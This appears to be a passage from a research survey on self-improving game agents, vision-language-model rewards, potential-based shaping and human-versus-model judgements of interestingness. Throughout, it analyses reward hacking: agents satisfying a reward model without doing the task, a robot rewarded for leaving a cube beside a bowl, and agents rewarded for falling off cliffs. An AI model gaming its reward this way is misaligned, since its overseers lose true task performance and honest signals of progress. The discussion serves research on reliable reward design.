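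To calibrate reward models, the team asked people to judge recorded attempts, either by stating whether a player had succeeded or by choosing the more successful of two attempts at the same task. The team then adjusted the rubric's prompt until the scores fitted people's preferences on a small set of these pairs. Motif trains a new network on preference labels, but the SIMA 2 team used the preferences only to guide its choice of prompt.

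A score s agrees with a human preference for attempt A over attempt B when

$$s(A) > s(B).$$

This condition concerns only the order of the scores. Suppose people rank three attempts from worst to best, and one prompt gives them scores of 30, 45 and 60 while another gives 55, 70 and 85 (invented numbers). Both sets of scores match every human preference, but with a success threshold of 50, the first yields one success and the second yields three. Preference pairs alone therefore can't show that 50 is the right threshold. The yes-or-no ratings could, but the team mentions only the pairs when describing how it arrived at the rubric.

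The paper also doesn't report how many pairs the team used, or how often the final scores agreed with people's judgements on new pairs. Without that agreement rate, it is hard to tell whether the prompt captures human judgement in general or only fits a few examples. Some disagreement is unavoidable because people differ among themselves, which is why the SIMA Team collected five independent ratings per video when it used human raters to evaluate agents.

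### Practising a fixed set of tasks

The team tested the loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. ASKA came out in early access in June 2024, so Gemini's training data probably contains less about it than about a game like Minecraft. In the first experiment, people rather than the task setter chose the tasks, which let the team measure improvement on a fixed set. The tasks included picking up sticks, sleeping in the shelter, approaching the rain collector and opening the workshop hut's menu.

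At first, the agent scored above 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. After an unspecified number of practice rounds, it scored above 50 on all of them. It had learned, for example, to recognise the rain collector and to put out a campfire. Its average score also rose above that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours, although it didn't beat them on every task.

The reward model that supplied the training scores also scored these results, so an agent that had learned to satisfy the rubric without properly doing the tasks could produce the same rising curve. The comparison with people has a further weakness, because the agent, unlike the players, had practised repeatedly for this rubric. A player who took a detour to look at the scenery could lose points even after completing the task.

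The SIMA Team already had a more independent measure, a set of automatic tests for ASKA that check for text on the screen. Before any self-improvement, SIMA 2 did better on these tests than its predecessor, SIMA 1. People who had never played ASKA tried 25 of the tasks and succeeded about 32 per cent of the time, counting only their first attempts because people learn the game within two or three tasks. The paper doesn't report the agent's results on these tests after self-improvement, which would have shown whether its higher scores reflected greater skill.

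### Open practice and a shelter

In the second ASKA experiment, the task setter chose the tasks. It was prompted to focus on skills that help a player progress, such as gathering resources, crafting, using menus and building. The agent struggled at first with ASKA's crafting menu, which is unlike those in the training games. The task setter assigned extra practice on crafting, and the agent eventually learned it.

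To test the self-improved agent, a person guided it through the game's technology tree, which shows what a player must gather and build to unlock further items. The agent got much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2, and built a shelter within an hour.

This is the strongest evidence that the loop works. The game, not the reward model, determines whether a shelter exists, so an agent that had only learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes would probably not have got so far. But a person supplied the instructions, so the test measures how well the agent carries out a plan. The team lists long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checking among SIMA 2's remaining weaknesses.

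The experiment also leaves unclear how much the task setter contributed. The paper doesn't compare the agent with one that practised human-written tasks for the same length of time. An agent that practised a short list of gathering and crafting tasks written by someone who knew the game might also have reached the shelter. The paper also doesn't state how many attempts each agent had at the technology tree.

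### Practice in generated worlds

The team also ran the loop in Genie 3, a model that generates a world from a text description or an image and updates it in real time as the agent acts. The agent practised tasks in photorealistic urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and was then tested in natural scenes, where one task was to reach a red mushroom. Most tasks involved navigating to something.

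Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and the self-improved agent also outscored the original on most of the natural ones. This transfer makes it unlikely that the agent had merely memorised the urban scenes. It is weaker evidence that the agent had become better by human standards, because the Gemini reward model scored both sets. For example, if the reward model gave higher scores to agents that walk briskly in a straight line, even towards the wrong object, an agent that learned to do this in the city would score higher in the forest too.

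A generated world also has no ordinary game program that records where the mushroom is, so nobody can write a conventional test to check the reward model, and people would have to watch the videos instead. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own experience, lists overfitting to imperfect simulated environments as one of the field's difficulties and describes a search for more reliable reward models.

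*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, October 2026) introduced Genie 3's successor, which adds sound and lets Gemini models steer the simulation. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that Google DeepMind sees such worlds as a possible training ground for agents like SIMA, but gives no results. Scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. That is long enough for short tasks such as reaching a mushroom, but far less than the hour the agent had for its shelter. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, Gemini can also direct the simulation by planning steps and checking frames. If Google DeepMind used this arrangement to train SIMA, Gemini models would help create the world as well as set the tasks, attempt them and score the attempts.

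### Achievable tasks and interesting ones

In its basic version, the task setter is asked only for achievable tasks. This rules out impossible goals, but not the endless trivial ones that OMNI's model of interestingness was meant to exclude. The SIMA Team notes that the task setter can also track the agent's performance and favour tasks that are interesting to learn and likely to bring learning progress. The paper reports no experiment comparing this version with the basic one.

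In ASKA, the researchers told the task setter to focus on progress in the game. The game's designers had already decided what counts as progress, so the task setter had much less need to judge what was interesting. This instruction is sensible for training a game-playing companion. But a generated street has no technology tree, so a task setter there would need some other way to decide what is worth doing. The Genie 3 experiment didn't test this, because it measured improvement on a given set of training tasks.

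The SIMA 2 paper also suggests that the agent could keep inventing and learning new tasks endlessly. The evidence for this is thin, since the only reported test of the task setter was in one game. The paper doesn't report how many different tasks the setter produced, or whether they became repetitive. OMNI-EPIC did measure how varied its tasks were.

### Mistakes that the models share

Because the task setter, the agent and the reward model all come from the Gemini family, they may make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent goes to a barrel instead of the rain collector in 20 per cent of its attempts, and the reward model always accepts the right object. If the reward model mistook the barrel for a rain collector only one time in five, independently of the agent, 4 per cent of all attempts would be false successes. If both models always confused the same barrel with the rain collector, the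 figure would be 20 per cent. The agent would then keep learning to visit the barrel, with a perfect record on the task. (These numbers are invented, and the paper doesn't measure how often such errors coincide.)

The agent and the reward model probably overlap less than their shared name implies. The agent has had extensive extra training on human play, and the reward model judges a finished video, which is easier than choosing actions in real time. People's preferences also influenced the reward model's prompt, but this calibration can correct only mistakes that appear in the small set of pairs, which may not include an unfamiliar object from a new game.

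Google DeepMind has given only a small group of academics and game developers early access to SIMA 2, so outside evidence has to come from similar systems. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a loop in which a single model, Gemma-4-31B, proposed tasks in Game Boy games, attempted them and judged its own success. If it judged an attempt successful, it practised the task again from a starting position changed by a few random button presses. The researchers then trained a model to imitate the attempts that passed this second round.

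The researchers evaluated the model on 500 tasks in ten games, using tests that compare the screen with known images and don't rely on the model's judgement. Average task completion fell from 40.7 to 22.6 per cent. In Pokémon Red, one of the games used for practice, it fell from 38.8 to 8.2 per cent. The drop was larger still in games the model hadn't practised, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting. They suspect the main cause was the model's inability to tell whether it had completed a task, but they didn't test this by substituting a better judge.

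Two differences may explain SIMA 2's better result in ASKA. Its agent had learned from a large amount of human play before it began to practise alone, and its developers had checked the reward model's scores against human preferences. But the Game Boy model had also judged every attempt in its training set a success, and only separate tests showed that the training had made it worse.

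## Vision-language models that score progress, and what their errors do

A score for a finished attempt, such as the one Gemini gives in SIMA 2, doesn't show which of the agent's steps helped. A vision-language model can also reward an agent during the attempt, by judging from camera images how close the agent is to a goal stated in words. These judgements are often wrong. The harm an error does depends on whether the judgement is too high or too low, and on how the training method turns judgements into rewards.

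### From matching words to comparing pictures

The simplest method uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns the current image and the goal text into vectors, and the reward is their cosine similarity, the same measure that ELLM applies to two texts. Researchers call this a zero-shot reward model because it needs no training on the task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, describe such scores as noisy and very sensitive to the wording of the goal. When they tested CLIP on pairs of pictures from a drawer-opening task, it ranked them correctly only 7 per cent of the time, much worse than chance.

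Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues (2023), in *FoMo rewards*, explain one weakness of this approach. CLIP registers which objects are in a picture but often misses how they relate, so it can recognise a person and a hat without recognising that the person is wearing the hat. It also largely ignores the order of steps. Lubana and colleagues therefore score the whole video of an attempt. A vision model encodes the frames, a small trained network converts them into a form that a language model can process, and the reward is the probability that the language model assigns to the instruction I, given the video:

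$$\log P(I\mid o_1,\dots,o_t)=\sum_n \log P(i_n\mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\,i_1,\dots,i_{n-1})$$

Here o_1 to o_t are the frames so far, and i_n is the n-th word or word fragment of the instruction. Harder tasks take longer, so the small network could learn to guess the instruction from the length of the video. To counter this, Lubana and colleagues also trained it on reversed videos and on single frames repeated to the same length. They report higher scores for correct attempts than for similar incorrect ones, but they didn't train an agent on the score, so they didn't test whether an agent would exploit it.

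RL-VLM-F (2024) applies Motif's approach to images. A vision-language model labels which of two pictures from the agent's experience is closer to the stated goal, and a reward model learns from these labels. Unlike Motif, RL-VLM-F keeps collecting labels while the agent trains.

### Scoring a state and scoring a change

Chen and colleagues' VLM-AR3L trains two reward models on the same labels. The absolute model scores single pictures, as in RL-VLM-F. The relative model takes two pictures and estimates the probability that one is closer to the goal than the other.

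Chen and colleagues give two reasons for adding the relative model. The first is that absolute scores shift as the agent meets new situations and the reward model retrains. They scored one expert recording with the reward models from 512,000 and 942,000 steps into training. The absolute rewards differed substantially, while the running total of the relative rewards was more consistent.

The second reason is that some goals can't be expressed as a score for each state. In a small test environment called RingWorld, the agent has to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. If every clockwise step from A to B to C and back to A is progress, the scores would have to satisfy r(A) < r(B) < r(C) < r(A), which is impossible. A relative model can still rate each position as better than the one before it. Agents learned the task when trained on the relative reward but failed when trained on the absolute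 reward.

During training, VLM-AR3L compares the current picture s_t with the one from k = 16 steps earlier, since neighbouring frames look too much alike. Let p⁺ be the estimated probability that the current picture is better, and p⁻ the estimated probability that the earlier one is better when the network receives the two in the opposite order. The relative reward is

$$R^{\text{rel}}_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p^+>\tau \text{ and } p^-<1-\tau\\ -1 & \text{if } p^->\tau \text{ and } p^+<1-\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

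with τ = 0.52. If p⁺ is 0.6 and p⁻ is 0.4, the agent earns 1. If both are 0.6, the network has favoured whichever picture came first, and the agent earns nothing. Without this check, performance dropped notably. The full reward is the average of the absolute and relative rewards, after VLM-AR3L scales both to the same range.

### Results in Minecraft and on robot tasks

Chen and colleagues tested ten tasks, using Gemini 2.0 Flash as the labeller. In the four Minecraft tasks, the agent sees only the first-person image and has 500 steps. It starts with the right equipment and with the animal or spider nearby, so these are short tasks with fixed goals rather than open-ended play. The table gives success rates in per cent.

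| Source of reward | Fight a spider | Milk a cow | Shear a sheep | Hunt a cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, for partial progress | 99 | 38 | 67 | 58 |
| Success only | 84 | 37 | 47 | 15 |
| CLIP | 59 | 37 | 40 | 2 |
| CLIP variant trained on Minecraft videos | 11 | 31 | 20 | 9 |
| RL-VLM-F | 53 | 50 | 47 | 29 |
| VLM-AR3L | 85 | 95 | 70 | 52 |

VLM-AR3L beat the other model-based rewards on all four tasks. It beat the human-written reward by a large margin only on the cow-milking task and did worse on the spider and hunting tasks, although the paper claims that it surpasses carefully designed human rewards in several tasks.

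The exact figures warrant some caution. The paper describes three runs per method, with five test episodes at each run's best checkpoint. Picking the best checkpoint inflates every method's results. Five episodes also can't produce the 95 per cent success rate that the paper reports with a standard error of zero, so the researchers must have counted more episodes or averaged them in some other way.

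The other six tasks were balancing a pole, straightening a rope, moving a glass of water, pushing a ball into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole and opening a drawer. VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F both succeeded every time on all six, so these tasks show no benefit from the relative reward. CLIP's reward also succeeded every time with the pole, the rope and the ball, but only 67 per cent of the time with the cube, 33 per cent with the drawer and never with the water.

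### How often the labels are wrong

Chen and colleagues checked each labeller on 100 pairs of pictures per task. The second picture was an improvement in half of the pairs, so guessing would be right about half the time. Two other projects make similar checks. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used small models that run on a single graphics processor. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) had language models compare written descriptions of a grid world.

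| Labeller | What it compared | Wrong labels, range across tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | pictures, ten tasks | 9–42% | Chen and colleagues |
| CLIP | pictures, ten tasks | 33–93% | Chen and colleagues |
| Ovis2, 16 billion parameters | pictures, four robot-arm tasks | 41–52% | Müller and Kudenko |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | pictures, three kitchen tasks | 25–40% | Müller and Kudenko |
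| GPT-4 | text, three grid tasks | 0–2% | Lin and colleagues |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | text, three grid tasks | 31–46% | Lin and colleagues |

The rows aren't a fair ranking of the models because the tasks differ. Gemini 2.0 Flash dates from December 2024, and its figures here are for the short prompt that Chen and colleagues used in training. In their main table, Gemini's accuracy is at least 70 per cent on every task, but two of those figures come from a longer prompt. With the short prompt, Gemini was right about the glass of water only 58 per cent of the time, yet the agents trained on its labels always succeeded.

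Agents can learn from such poor labels because a reward model averages over many of them, and random mistakes partly cancel. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to correct rankings until only 60 per cent were right. Agents learned nothing from one ranking per pair, but came close to the best possible result with ten independent rankings per pair.

But real errors aren't always random. Ovis2 preferred the second picture in 81 to 94 per cent of comparisons, whichever order the pictures came in. Müller and Kudenko draw pairs at random, so this bias favours good and bad pictures equally. It would do more harm if a training method asked the model whether the latest frame improves on an earlier one, because the model would report progress at almost every step. VLM-AR3L protects against this particular mistake by checking pairs in both orders.

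### Why a false success does more harm than a missed one

An accuracy figure combines false positives, where the model rewards something the agent hasn't achieved, and false negatives, where it withholds a reward the agent has earned.

Suppose a robot has to put a cube in a bowl and receives a reward of 1 whenever a judge accepts the final picture (all numbers here are invented). When it aims for the bowl, it succeeds half the time and otherwise drops the cube on the floor. It can also put the cube down beside the bowl, which it always manages to do. One judge rejects 40 per cent of successes and never accepts a failure. The other accepts every success but also 60 per cent of cubes beside the bowl, perhaps because the camera angle hides the gap.

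| What the robot does | True success rate | Average reward with missed successes | Average reward with false successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| aims for the bowl | 50% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| puts the cube beside the bowl | 0% | 0 | 0.60 |

With the first judge, aiming for the bowl still brings the highest reward, so the robot learns the right task from a weaker signal. With the second, the robot gets more reward by putting the cube beside the bowl. When it learns to do this, its reward rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while its true success rate falls from 50 per cent to zero.

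A test before training could easily favour the second judge. If half of the test pictures showed successes and 5 per cent showed a cube beside the bowl, the first judge would be wrong on 20 per cent of the pictures and the second on 3 per cent. Training then changes which pictures the judge receives. Once the robot has learned to leave the cube beside the bowl, the second judge is wrong on 60 per cent of its attempts.

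A useful test of a reward model therefore includes many near misses. In *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026) cite RoboReward, a dataset and benchmark of real robot attempts that includes failures and near misses. Their own reward compares the robot's camera image with images of earlier successes, and they plan to test it in a similar way, with cases such as objects beside the container or still held above it.

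Huang and colleagues found that false rewards hurt learning more than missed ones by damaging a correct reward in two ways. One version removed a percentage of the rewards for reaching subgoals. The other kept all of them and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering the same percentage of the map. The false rewards did more harm even though these agents could still earn every correct reward. With a real model as the judge, agents in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge collected rewards even for falling off cliffs, when their goal was to fetch a key and leave the room.

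Huang and colleagues also reduced the reward for any instruction that the model often marked as fulfilled, so frequent detections of "climbing the ladder" would earn less. In Montezuma's Revenge, combining this correction with their stricter threshold raised the score of agents that also had a novelty bonus from 0.178 to 0.279. In Crafter, the same combination lowered the score of agents without the bonus from 10.8 to 9.4. The correction reduces the reward both for frequent false alarms and for instructions the agent really does fulfill often.

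False negatives matter more when a model misses every instance of a necessary step, because the agent then gets no reward for learning it. ELLM's trained captioner did this with chopping grass. Huang and colleagues note that their tasks had very rare rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives. They add that rewarding a partly correct attempt can help exploration.

### Rewarding the change in a score

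The robot in the example benefits from the false reward because it can finish with the cube beside the bowl and keep what it has earned. Potential-based shaping takes such gains back. A function Φ, called the potential, scores how promising each state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the discounted new score minus the old one, in addition to the extrinsic reward:

$$r'_t=r^e_t+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

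Here γ is the discount factor, which is at most 1.

Suppose an agent stands before a closed door. It can open the door and then either walk through, which earns an extrinsic reward of 1 and ends the episode, or close the door again. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 1 when the door is open and 0 otherwise. The table compares walking through with opening and closing the door forever.

| Reward | Open and walk through | Open and close forever |
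|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic only | 0.9 | 0 |
| Extrinsic plus a bonus of 1 for each opening | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5.26 |
| Extrinsic plus shaping | 0.9 + 0.9 × (1 − 1) = 0.9 | 0 |

The agent receives the plain bonus each time it opens and closes the door, so it does best by never leaving the door. With shaping, opening the door gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and closing it gives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The −1 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.9, and the two rewards sum to zero.

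The same cancellation happens on every path. When the shaping rewards over T steps are added up with their discounts, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Müller and Kudenko trace this result to Ng and colleagues in 1999, and add that it still holds if the potential changes during training. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, cites a proof that shaping is equivalent to giving the agent particular initial estimates of how good its actions are. Experience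 can then correct the errors that a wrong potential introduces into those estimates.

With shaping, the robot in the cube example would lose the reward for a cube beside the bowl when the episode ended. It might try that placement for a while, but it would earn the extrinsic reward only for a cube in the bowl.

### A potential learned from a vision-language model

Shaping needs a potential, and writing one by hand takes expert knowledge of the task. Müller and Kudenko learn it from a vision-language model's preferences between pictures. Every so often during training, the model labels a batch of 20 random pairs from the agent's experience, and a network r_ψ learns to score pictures from the labels. The potential is

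$$\Phi(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the episode ends in } s\\ 0.9\,\sigma(r_\psi(s)) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The factor 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1. In the door example, the step through the doorway earned 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent got no encouragement at the moment it succeeded. With a potential of at most 0.9, that step always earns something.

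The experiments covered seven robot tasks, with five runs per method. The environment gave a reward of 1 for each step with the object at its goal. In the five tasks where the labels were better than chance, shaping sped up learning compared with this reward alone. Adding RL-VLM-F's learned score directly to the environment's reward helped about as much in two of these tasks but interfered with learning in the other three. In the remaining two tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the labels were no better than guessing. Shaping helped only slightly there, but it didn't make results worse than the environment's reward alone.

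Müller and Kudenko also replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong labels at a fixed rate, and trained 20 agents at each rate on the door task. The labels sped up learning even when only 60 per cent of them were right. When every label was wrong, the agents did badly at first but eventually learned to open the door.

This supports the theory, but the theory concerns only which policy is best, not how soon an agent finds it. A bad potential can keep an agent away from a rare reward for the whole training run. Shaping also depends on differences between absolute scores, and those differences can be unreliable when the scores are. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, a relative reward calculated from such differences did worse than their separately trained relative model. However, the theory's guarantee doesn't cover that model, because it can reward an agent for going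 round in a circle. RingWorld requires circling, but in most tasks rewarding it would be a fault.

Some researchers deliberately give up the guarantee. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents in two text-based worlds and use a fixed foundation model to judge the agents' progress. They derive an ordered list of milestones from the task description and one expert's successful attempt, and the foundation model places each situation on that list. On average across seven models, 74.7 per cent of placements and 92.5 per cent of comparisons between two situations were correct.

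Zhao and colleagues turn these placements into potentials, but they discount later rewards more steeply than the shaping formula does, by a factor of γρ per step with ρ below 1, so the intermediate potentials no longer cancel. In the door example with ρ = 0.5, opening the door would add 0.9 and closing it would subtract only 0.45, so a round would yield a net gain. In return, the agent gets more credit for progress along the way. In all six comparisons, success rates were higher than with training on the final outcome alone, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. The reward still included the final outcome as determined by the environment, which limits what an agent could gain from the evaluator's mistakes.

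### When no extrinsic reward can be trusted

Shaping preserves the policy that is best under the extrinsic reward, which isn't useful if that reward is missing or wrong. With no extrinsic reward, every policy's total reward is −Φ(s₀), so an agent that solves a hard problem scores the same as one that stands still.

Lin and colleagues train agents without an extrinsic reward, using the difference between the language model's scores for successive states. They don't set the score to zero at the end of an episode, so the agent's undiscounted rewards add up to its final score minus its initial score. This rewards progress, but it also rewards finishing in a state that the model overrates. If the model gives contradictory rankings for two states, their scores move closer together and the reward for going from one to the other shrinks towards zero. Uncertain judgements therefore do little harm,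 but confident mistakes still lead the agent towards the wrong states. They report that their reward led to reward hacking unless they added a penalty for each step or discounted later rewards.

In open-ended learning, shaping is therefore most useful after something else has chosen a task and supplied a sound test of success. OMNI's agents in Crafter had such tests, so a vision-language model could have guided them towards a chosen task without changing what counts as success. If a foundation model also judges success, shaping preserves the policy that is best according to that model's judgements, including the mistaken ones. When the agent is supposed to find outcomes that people would consider worthwhile, the proxy observer's judgement is usually the only reward available, so there is no extrinsic reward for shaping to preserve.

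## Whether people and models find the same things interesting

Researchers can check a model's claim that a drawer is open by looking at the drawer, but they have to ask people to check its claim that a task is interesting. OMNI assumes that foundation models have absorbed human interest from what people write, but its experiments couldn't test this. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison by having people and language models rate the same mathematics problems.

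The researchers recruited 63 people online who had some college mathematics, and asked anyone who didn't find mathematics interesting not to take part. Each participant rated ten problems for interest and difficulty, from 0 to 100, after thinking about each for at least a minute. The full set had 18 problems: eight from American school contests, a variant of each (with larger numbers or one step fewer, for instance), and two controls. One control was "What is 28 + 13?", and the researchers excluded anyone who rated its interest above 90. Participants saw both controls but only one version of each contest problem, so about thirty people rated each version.

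Twelve language models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5, rated every problem 20 times. Neither the people nor the models received a definition of "interesting". In a separate survey, 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad described what makes a problem interesting to them.

### Agreement on average ratings

For each model, Mishra and colleagues averaged the ratings of each problem and compared these averages with the human ones. They used R², the squared correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of averages have a perfect linear relation and 0 when they have none. R² ignores differences in scale, so a model that rated every problem 30 points too high could still score 1. The models scored between about 0.48 and 0.78, with the Mistral family at the top.

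A model can't realistically score perfectly, because another thirty people would have given slightly different averages, and no model can predict that chance variation. Mishra and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling, which is how much of the human data is predictable, by repeatedly splitting the participants at random into two halves and comparing the halves' averages. The mean R² was 0.72, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.53 to 0.87. Most of the models' scores fall within this interval, so the study can't establish which of them agree with people as well as people agree with each other.

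The best model's 0.78 may seem to break through the ceiling, but the ceiling of 0.72 describes two half-samples, and the averages of a half-sample are noisier than those of the whole group. A standard correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates the reliability of the whole group's averages from the correlation r between the halves:

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

An R² of 0.72 corresponds to r ≈ 0.85, which gives a score of about 0.92 for a model that captured everything these people share. The best of the twelve models scored 0.78, which is some way below that but still high for a quality that nobody defined.

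The choice of problems probably increased the measured agreement between people and models. Almost everyone finds 28 + 13 dull, and in a set of only 18 problems, one such extreme case can raise R² considerably. Choosing tasks for a curriculum requires finer distinctions, among tasks that are all plausible.

### The spread of opinion

Two sets of ratings can have the same average and still describe very different opinions. Mishra and colleagues therefore also measured the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points by which ratings must move to turn one set into the other. For two sets of n ratings each, sorted from lowest to highest, it is

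$$W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|x_{(i)}-y_{(i)}\big|$$

Suppose four people and two models rate one problem as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Rater | Ratings | Average | Distance from the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 20, 40, 80, 100 | 60 | – |
| Model A, asked four times | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Model B, asked four times | 30, 50, 70, 90 | 60 | 10 |

Both models predict the average exactly, but only Model B's answers reflect the fact that some people like the problem and others don't.

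In the study, the distance between two halves of the human sample was 9.5. Mistral 7B came closest, at 12.4, while GPT-5 was at 21.2 and OpenAI's o3 was furthest, at 21.9. Unlike R², the distance also grows when a model's ratings are too high or too low overall, so these figures reflect more than a lack of variety.

Mistral 7B's good result came at a temperature of 1.0, which makes its answers fairly random. At 0.3 its distance rose to 19.0. Much of the apparent match in opinion may therefore be random variation that happens to be about as wide as the spread in people's answers. Human disagreement has more structure, since someone who dislikes geometry will probably dislike the next geometry problem too, whereas repeated random answers from one model needn't follow any consistent taste.

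### Pooling several models

Combining models helped. Mishra and colleagues tried all 4,083 possible pools of two or more models and found that three Mistral models together with o3 had the smallest distance, 9.07. The largest was 20.6, for GPT-5 with o3. To check that the best result wasn't luck, they also selected pools on four-fifths of the problems and tested them on the rest, where the distance was 9.13. Although o3 was the worst match by itself, it was in all three of the best pools, presumably because it gave ratings that the Mistral models seldom gave.

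A training loop can't directly use the spread of ratings across a pool of models, because it needs one reward or one decision at a time. Averaging the ratings would discard the variety that pooling recovered, and it may not improve the ranking either. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, had six language models and three trained people rate 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. The models' averaged ratings correlated at 0.50 with the human ratings, compared with 0.52 for the best single model.

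A curriculum could instead pick one model from the pool at random for each decision, though neither study tested this. The agent would then still get some practice on a task that half the models label interesting, whereas a majority vote might exclude it.

### Interest mistaken for difficulty

The mathematics study also compared each rater's interest ratings with their difficulty ratings. Among people, the average R² between the two was 0.47, with wide variation from person to person. For the four reasoning models, which work through a question in writing before they answer, R² was between 0.90 and 0.96, so their interest ratings added little information beyond their difficulty ratings. R² was 0.86 for GPT-5, and only Llama 4 Scout (0.62) and Mistral 7B (0.41) were well below the other models.

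The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The human figure comes from individuals who rated each problem once, while each model's figure comes from averages over 20 answers. Averaging reduces random variation, which tends to raise a correlation. Averaging people's ratings too would make the comparison fairer, and might well raise the human figure above 0.47. Mistral 7B's low value doesn't necessarily mean it has better judgement, because most of the Mistral models matched people's difficulty ratings poorly.

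A model's agreement with people about what is interesting is less impressive if its ratings mostly track difficulty. When problems range from 28 + 13 to a hard system of equations, a rater who considered only difficulty would agree with people fairly often. A more informative test would compare problems that people find equally hard and check whether models can still pick out the ones people enjoy.

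The Olympiad survey suggests what such a rater would miss. The reasons competitors most often chose for finding a particular problem interesting were a simple and elegant statement, an elegant solution, and a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques. The list of reasons didn't include difficulty, so the survey can't show how much they cared about it. Competitors also disagreed about how important each of 11 reasons is in general, using the whole scale from "not important" to "very important". Most models gave only one or two different answers for each reason, even over 50 attempts. Two of the Mistral models again came closest to the human pattern.

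Confusing interest with difficulty could harm a curriculum. Suppose an agent in a building game can choose among three tasks, and the curriculum works like OMNI's, multiplying a task's weight by 0.001 if the proxy observer rates it boring. Suppose the proxy's interest rating equals the task's difficulty, and ratings above 50 count as interesting. The numbers are invented.

| Task | Weight from learning progress | People's interest | Difficulty | Practice if people judged | Practice if the proxy judges |
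|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| build a bridge over a stream | 0.20 | 80 | 40 | 66.6% | 0.1% |
| light a signal fire | 0.10 | 70 | 30 | 33.3% | 0.05% |
| carry 60 stones across the map, one by one | 0.20 | 20 | 85 | 0.1% | 99.85% |

The agent spends nearly all its time carrying stones. Selecting tasks by learning progress doesn't prevent this, because the agent is improving at the task. Learning progress does filter out tasks that the agent has mastered or can't yet learn, so a curriculum needs the proxy observer to judge the part of interest that difficulty doesn't explain. The mathematics study gives its weakest evidence on that part.

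A real system might avoid this extreme because its prompt can include examples of boring tasks, as OMNI's does. But a prompt can also make the confusion worse. For example, OMNI-EPIC's second check lets a task pass just because it isn't too easy.

### Photographs

*Visual Interestingness Decoded* (Abdullahu and Grabner, 2025) compared GPT-4o with online workers on 1,000 photographs from Flickr. When first asked whether a single photograph was interesting, both GPT-4o and the workers said yes to nearly all of them, so the question didn't help tell the photographs apart. Any system that asks a model for a yes-or-no verdict on one task at a time could have the same problem.

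They then formed 2,500 pairs and asked which picture was more interesting. They showed GPT-4o every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. In 36 per cent of pairs it chose whichever picture came second, so they dropped those pairs. The table shows how often its choice matched the majority of five workers on the rest, where guessing would match half the time.

| Pairs | Agreement with the majority |
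|---|---|
| all | 66.2% |
| at least four of the five workers agreed | 73.8% |
| workers split three to two | 56.5% |

Workers reached the stronger consensus on 56.3 per cent of pairs. Where they split, even a perfect model of human taste could do little better than guess, so the middle row is the best measure of GPT-4o's judgement. Agreement there is well above chance, but GPT-4o still contradicts a clear human preference about a quarter of the time. In one pair, all five workers preferred a bird to a metal sculpture of an insect, while GPT-4o chose the sculpture every time and praised its craftsmanship. Agreement was also low for pictures of musicians on stage.

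Some of the disagreement may be due to careless answers, since the workers earned one cent per pair. Abdullahu and Grabner trained a small ranking model on the workers' choices, and it predicted human choices correctly 77.5 per cent of the time. The same model trained on GPT-4o's choices reached 73.4 per cent. Replacing human labels with GPT-4o's therefore lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points for everyday photographs, which is encouraging for systems such as SENSEI that train a reward model on a foundation model's comparisons of images. However, the result may not carry over to a robot's camera images, which are less varied and less attractive than photographs on Flickr.

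### Games and research ideas

Choosing a game to play is closer to what a curriculum does. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 121 two-player games, most of them new variants of noughts and crosses. More than 450 people took part, and about 20 people rated each game on how much fun it would be, before playing it. Models that answered at once matched these ratings poorly. Models that reasoned in writing first did better, but more advanced ones weren't consistently closer to people's ratings. For one game, people's ratings formed two groups. Most models' ratings didn't show this split, but GPT-5's did.

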